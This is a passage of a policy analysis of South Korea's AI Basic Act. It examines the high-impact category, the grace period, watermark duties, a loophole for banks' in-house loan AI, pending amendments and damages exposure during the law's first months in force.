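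Chang also objects to how MSIT runs impact assessments. MSIT controls the budget and staff and gives the work to its own agencies. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026), Chang says MSIT did not consult the Human Rights Commission. Chang adds that the draft rules covered privacy and discrimination but left out rights to health and fair working conditions. MSIT could fix both problems without the Assembly, but only the Assembly could make assessments compulsory.

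### A narrow category that companies apply to themselves

MSIT could have used the decree to add fields to the high-impact list, but its drafts added none, and Park, writing after the final decree, lists only the ten in the statute. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, a report for the newspaper Hankyung, gives an example of what this leaves out. In August 2025 Hyundai Steel deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, and critics called them a means of monitoring workers. The draft rules generally excluded surveillance technology from the high-impact category unless it directly threatened life or physical safety, although the statute also covers serious effects on fundamental rights.

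MSIT narrowed the high-impact category further in its guideline. According to Park's summary, the January version includes fully automated hiring, fully automated decisions on some public services, and certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects. The guideline excludes most uses in which a person takes part in the decision. MSIT replied that the high-impact rules are for future risks, since few systems qualify yet. That reply addresses companies' fear of overregulation, but the civil society groups see it as confirmation that the duties protect almost nobody today.

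Companies also classify their own systems first, and only they can ask MSIT to confirm the classification. A rejected applicant who thinks a vendor misclassified its tool has no right to request a ruling. The applicant could report a suspected violation, but MSIT ordinarily opens no investigations during the grace period. Self-classification comes from the statute, but MSIT itself chose to add no fields and to set a strict test of seriousness. It could change the test by rewriting a guideline, as it already did once in January.

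### No bans, and an exclusion for defence

Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, told Hankyung that the EU bans facial recognition in public spaces, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while the Korean Act bans nothing. Oh slightly overstates the EU's ban on facial recognition, which covers live use by police and has exceptions. But Oh is right about the Korean Act, which has no article on prohibited practices. Only the National Assembly could add one. MSIT had the power to grant the Human Rights Commission's more modest request to treat such systems as high-impact. MSIT generally answers demands for more rules by citing its policy of minimum necessary regulation.

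Other Korean laws prohibit some uses of AI. Lee, writing for the Stimson Center, notes that making sexually explicit deepfakes for distribution can bring up to five years in prison, and that election law bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. These laws mainly apply to the person who makes the image. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Under the AI Basic Act, xAI would only have had to label the results. The deepfake laws also don't cover employers that use software to read workers' emotions.

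The statute also contains the exclusion for AI used only for defence or national security, but MSIT chose who decides which systems qualify. The November draft gave that power to the defence minister and the heads of the National Intelligence Service and the police. The Human Rights Commission objected that the agencies could exempt their own systems too freely, in the area where AI most threatens the right to life. Biometric analysis for criminal investigations is on the high-impact list, so the exclusion does not cover all police AI. But a police chief who can designate a system as national security AI can remove it from that list. The Commission proposed review by the Strategy Committee, which would have added a modest check while keeping the exclusion in place.

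### Weak penalties and Min's argument

The Assembly also capped fines at 30 million won. The EU's maximum is 35 million euros, about 2,000 times as much, but that applies only to banned practices, and the maximum for most other breaches is 15 million euros. South Korea looks less lenient on timing, since the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until December 2027, although its bans already apply. MSIT, rather than the Assembly, decided on the Korean grace period, which it defended as putting promotion before regulation.

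Soon after the September draft, Kyoungsic Min, a privacy counsel at the firm VeraSafe, combined these complaints in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Min argued that MSIT had neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and shrinking its reach. The delay was the grace period, which MSIT said in its own documents would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". In Min's view, MSIT shrank the law's reach by adding no high-impact fields, setting a compute threshold ten times the EU's, excusing deployers whose suppliers had complied, and requiring few foreign companies to appoint a representative.

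The first half of the argument has held up well. Min expected a grace period of several years, and MSIT has promised only one. But MSIT later extended the grace period to cover investigations, so companies face even less scrutiny in that year than the September draft implied. The second half is right about the high-impact list and about the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which no Korean model reached in March 2026, according to Park.

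Min overstates the other two points. The exemption for deployers is only partial, and a foreign company must appoint a representative once its AI revenue reaches 10 billion won, so that duty does not apply only to the largest technology companies. MSIT created the bigger gap when it decided to treat businesses that use AI as "users", a decision Min did not discuss.

Min concluded that effective oversight would have to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, the country's privacy law, which has a strong enforcement agency. The case of Iruda, a chatbot that the start-up Scatter Lab released in December 2020, partly supports this. Chang's institute complained to the Human Rights Commission about Iruda, and the Commission dismissed the complaint because it was not human. In April 2021, however, the privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab, which had used the KakaoTalk messages of about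 600,000 people without permission. In August 2025 a court awarded damages to some of those people.

Privacy law worked in the Iruda case because the company had misused personal data, but a hiring tool can rank people unfairly using lawfully held data. Privacy law also had not prevented gaps in the chatbot company's records. Chang says that when the regulator asked how many of the people in the data were under 14, the company replied that it did not keep such records. The AI Basic Act requires operators to keep records only for high-impact AI, and a companion chatbot like Iruda would probably not qualify.

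## What the first months in force show about the disputed points

Companies feared that the Act would burden them with unclear duties and open them to inspections, while civil society groups expected it to protect hardly anyone. By early December 2026, the duties had applied for more than ten months, long enough to show where companies struggle with the rules. It is much less clear how MSIT will use its powers, because the grace period has kept most of them out of use.

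### Enforcement

It is unconfirmed whether MSIT has opened a fact-finding investigation, issued a corrective order or fined anyone under the Act. No official tally has surfaced, and two Korean press accounts of problems with the Act mention no such case: *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026), on companies' difficulties in September, and *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026), on experts' criticisms in November. A lack of cases would be unsurprising, since MSIT has promised to investigate only cases of serious social harm during the grace period. It would not show that companies comply or that nobody has been harmed. It also remains to be seen whether malicious complaints will lead to inspections, as companies fear.

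No figures have surfaced on how many companies have asked MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, or on how many requests it has decided. Published decisions would give companies real examples of what counts as high-impact, and civil society groups could see which systems MSIT excludes.

It is also unclear which foreign companies have appointed a domestic representative. The International Trade Administration explains who must appoint one but names no company that has. MSIT can fine a company for failing to appoint one without first issuing an order, so a public list would make it easier to check compliance before fines begin.

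No decision on extending or ending the grace period had become public by early December, seven weeks before the minimum term ends. At least one large foreign company, Amazon Web Services, approves of the cautious start. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that in October the company called the Korean Act a reference for regulation elsewhere, and describes a first year of guidance rather than punishment. Amazon Web Services belongs to BSA, which ten months earlier had asked the government to suspend the company duties altogether. The company's approval suggests that the pause in enforcement eased much of the industry's worry, but companies may judge the same duties differently once MSIT can fine them.

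### What companies asked the support desk

MSIT's support desk had received 461 online consultations by late September, according to 조. Of these, 212 (46 per cent) were about the transparency duties and 117 (25 per cent) about whether a system was high-impact.

Start-ups surveyed by Startup Alliance before the Act took effect worried less about labelling than about certification, which is voluntary. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, since a company can ask about a duty without finding it the most restrictive. But the shift makes sense, because every company with a generative AI service has to decide how to label its output, while few have to deal with the rest of the Act.

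The 117 questions about high-impact AI are harder to reconcile with the official position in January that only Level 4 self-driving vehicles met the definition. If companies could rely on that position, most would have little to ask, so the figures support the complaint that the criteria are unclear. The figures do not show how many different companies called or whether the answers helped, and they do not cover the people whom AI assesses.

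### The watermark dispute

Much of the confusion over transparency concerns output that leaves a company's service, such as a video a user downloads. Companies complain that the invisible, machine-readable mark is almost useless to them because MSIT also requires them to tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content.

A studio that offers a tool for making animated clips can still use an invisible mark to keep a logo off the picture, because it can show the notice on the download screen. The extra burden is small for that studio but larger for a company that supplies clips through another firm's service and has no screen of its own for notifying users.

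Only the person who downloads the clip sees the notice. People who receive the file later are not informed unless the platform where they watch it reads the mark and displays a label. Dropping the notice, as BSA wanted, would leave the person who downloads the clip uninformed too.

A legal expert quoted by 조 blames the statute, which makes AI business operators responsible for labelling without distinguishing visible marks from invisible ones. The expert would give the duty to the model's developer, who has the technical means to embed an invisible mark. This argument is good for invisible marks but weaker for visible notices, because the deployer controls the screen that the user sees. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would make developers responsible for the invisible mark and deployers for the visible notice, which fits the problem better than moving the whole duty to developers. An Assembly committee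 was reviewing a bill of this kind in September.

### Guidelines and notices still unfinished

MSIT has begun revising its guidelines on identifying high-impact AI and on the duties of those who operate it. Seoul Shinmun's *정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that the ministry aims to publish the new versions in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest. The ministry hopes the revisions will reduce confusion in fields such as health care and transport.

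January is also when the minimum grace period ends. If the revision slips towards June and MSIT does not extend the grace period, it could start enforcing the duties while companies are still following guidelines it plans to replace. A company that classified its product under the old guidelines might have to classify it again within months. MSIT could avoid this by publishing on time or by continuing to suspend sanctions for high-impact duties until the new guidelines are out. It would not need to suspend sanctions against generative services that fail to tell users about AI, because their duty to do so does not depend on the revision.

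Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, doubts that the criteria belong in this kind of guidance. Seon said people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant effect". Because the phrase determines who has duties at all, Seon wants the test in the statute or a binding decree instead of a notice. The National Human Rights Commission had similarly asked for the decree to specify the high-impact fields. A binding test would help companies plan and stop MSIT from narrowing the category by rewriting a guideline. MSIT could not correct mistakes as quickly, but amending a decree does not require the Assembly.

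MSIT published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact operators in March and one on safety for high-performance AI in July, but 박 reports that it had adopted neither by 29 October. It is unclear whether it has done so since. The statutory duties apply in the meantime, so companies have to meet them without the final instructions.

Business groups disagree about how soon MSIT should issue its notices. The Federation of Korean Industries wants MSIT to finish them quickly, because companies cannot tell what to prepare. In August, BSA asked MSIT to hold back the safety notice until work on revising the Act is complete. Waiting would spare companies from adapting twice, but the revision work has no announced end date, so the safety duty for the most powerful systems would lack detailed rules for an unknown period.

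### A bank that screens loans with its own AI

김 reports that at a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a case that exposes a gap in the Act's scope. In this case, a financial company such as a bank builds its own AI and uses it to screen loan applications. The Act names loan assessment as a possible high-impact use, and a system that decides who gets credit may well have a serious enough effect to qualify.

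The duties, however, fall only on AI business operators, which the Act defines by what they provide. The bank could argue that it is not a developer, because it supplies the AI to nobody, and not a deployer, because its customers receive a loan and no AI service. The system might then be high-impact without anyone having the duties that come with that status.

A bank could then refuse someone a loan, and the Act would not require it to tell the applicant beforehand that AI would assess the application. Kang stresses that applicants need to know this before they can contest the result or seek redress. The bank would also not have the other duties of high-impact operators, such as planning how to explain results.

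This leaves the loan applicant worse off than a job seeker ranked by a purchased hiring tool. The hiring tool's vendor is an operator and has to manage the tool's risks, even though it owes its duties mainly to the employer. A bank that builds its own system has no vendor, so if its argument succeeded, a lender could avoid the Act's duties by building a system instead of buying one.

Kang claims only that the Act's wording leaves room to argue that the bank is exempt, and that the government should close that gap. MSIT has made the argument easier by not treating companies that use AI for their own business as deployers. The best reply is that a loan decision is hardly internal when it mainly affects a customer. The lawyer 이, who does not treat every company that uses AI internally as a deployer, likewise advises closer review of AI that affects decisions on loans, insurance or jobs.

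The Federation of Korean Industries' proposed exemption for office AI would not help the bank, because it would not cover high-impact systems. MSIT could therefore grant the exemption and still reject the bank's argument, provided that the exemption depends on whom the AI affects. If it covered all "internal use", the bank could use it as a defence.

Kang also finds it unclear whether the item on the high-impact list that mentions loans and hiring covers setting insurance premiums, automated share trading or personnel decisions after hiring. Having a human make the decision does not settle whether a use is high-impact, because someone still has to work out how much the AI's score influenced the outcome. Kang does not want all these uses classed as high-impact, but wants the rules to specify which are.

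Some companies are considering adding their own "medium-risk" category for services that fall outside the high-impact class but could still harm consumers. This extra caution may help customers, unlike the precautionary paperwork that start-ups complained about in January. But it is voluntary, so a company can drop it when money is short.

### Amendments so far and the bills behind them

The changes that have become law mostly promote AI. The National Assembly merged nine bills into the first amendment and passed it on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The amendment mainly gave a legal basis to projects the government had already announced, according to MLex (2025). Under the parts that took effect on 21 July 2026, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have difficulty using AI are to receive support. These parts also created a scheme, separate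 from MSIT's confirmation of high-impact AI, for confirming that a product qualifies for the purchasing preference.

A further amendment, passed in October, requires government-supported projects that build AI training data to make the data available through AI Hub, a public data platform (Newspim, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*, 2026). It also provides for a single place to look up where public and private data are held. These measures may help start-ups that lack data, but they do not clarify which products are high-impact or give rejected applicants new rights.

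Bills in the Assembly would change the duties themselves, in both directions. Lawmakers proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August alone, according to 안. Besides the two July bills on labelling, they include:

- a bill by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party that would make operators set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems
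- a bill by Chae Hyun-il of the same party that would require public bodies to run security reviews and control access before they use AI
- a bill by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party that would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety
- a bill by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party that would add AI with a significant effect on job placement, work allocation or personnel management to the high-impact list

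Kim Sung-won's bill would designate models according to the danger they pose, so it could cover a model trained with less computing power than the current Act's threshold for the most powerful models. That would address an objection ITIF and CCIA raised against the threshold, though probably not in the way they hoped. The bill's effect would depend largely on how the state tested for danger and whether a company could appeal.

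Jeon's bill would settle one of Kang's questions by covering personnel decisions after hiring. But it would help workers less than it appears to unless the Assembly also changes who counts as an operator. An employer that bought software to assign shifts would still be a "user" in MSIT's view, and an employer that built its own could make the same argument as the bank.

Kim Hyun's bill deals with agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only producing an answer. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that agents make it harder to assign blame. An agent can take many steps in a short time, and a model that worked when its developer supplied it may develop a fault after an update. Jeong wants each company in the chain to have a defined role and to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. A person has to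 approve risky steps beforehand, since a check at the end may be too late, but requiring approval for every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Jeong still wants lawmakers to assess the costs and benefits of any new rule before adopting it.

### The government's direction

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed pacing the development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. On 16 September Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and a deputy prime minister, replied in a post that the country had no room to slow down. Bae argued that slowing down means something different for a country that is catching up than for one already ahead, and called instead for "speed responsibility", with fast development and brakes that work, according to *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (안, 2026).

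The closest the Act comes to such a brake is its safety duty for high-performance AI. According to Newsis's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'* (2026), this duty partly resembles Amodei's proposal because both add safety checks for the most advanced systems. But Amodei wants outside evaluation whenever AI reaches certain capabilities, while the Korean duty starts at a level of computing power, subject to two further conditions, and has the company assess its own system. When Bae wrote, the notice explaining how to carry out the duty was still a draft. Bae's argument is a reason to support Korean developers, but it does not justify leaving the notice unfinished.

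On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's whole four-year term. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they write new ones. It prefers clarifying current standards to giving companies new duties. It supports legislating quickly where misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot handle. Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, may get a separate law.

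Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. The framework does more for companies, because it generally favors clarity but adds new protection for the public only once a danger has become real and existing law has proved inadequate. A person who never learns that AI rejected their loan application will have trouble showing that either condition has been met.

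Much depends on what the government counts as clarification. It could state that a bank "provides" AI when it uses AI to judge its customers, which would fit the framework and close the gap Kang described. Giving affected persons an enforceable right to an explanation would look more like a new duty, even though the same committee told MSIT in February to protect them. Under the defence proposal, a separate law could add the independent review the Human Rights Commission asked for or leave the agencies to supervise themselves.

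### Damages claims

Fines may turn out to be a minor part of the risk for companies. 이데일리's *“AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다”…집단소송 대비해야* (2026) argues that they should worry more about large damages claims and class actions if high-impact AI causes harm. If 10,000 people each won 100,000 won (about $66), the company would owe 1 billion won, more than 30 times the maximum fine. The grace period does not protect companies from such lawsuits, because MSIT can suspend only its own sanctions.

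Winning such a case would be difficult because a claimant would ordinarily have to show that the company was at fault and that its AI caused the loss, and the company holds most of the evidence. The records that high-impact operators must keep could help if a court ordered the company to produce them. Jeong says the Act does not deal adequately with compensation and wants lawmakers to decide how it should fit with existing liability rules and insurance.

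The threat of damages is therefore weakest in cases where the Act itself gives the least protection, such as that of the bank's loan applicant. The applicant may not know there are grounds to sue, and if the bank is not an operator, the Act does not require it to keep the records that would prove the case.
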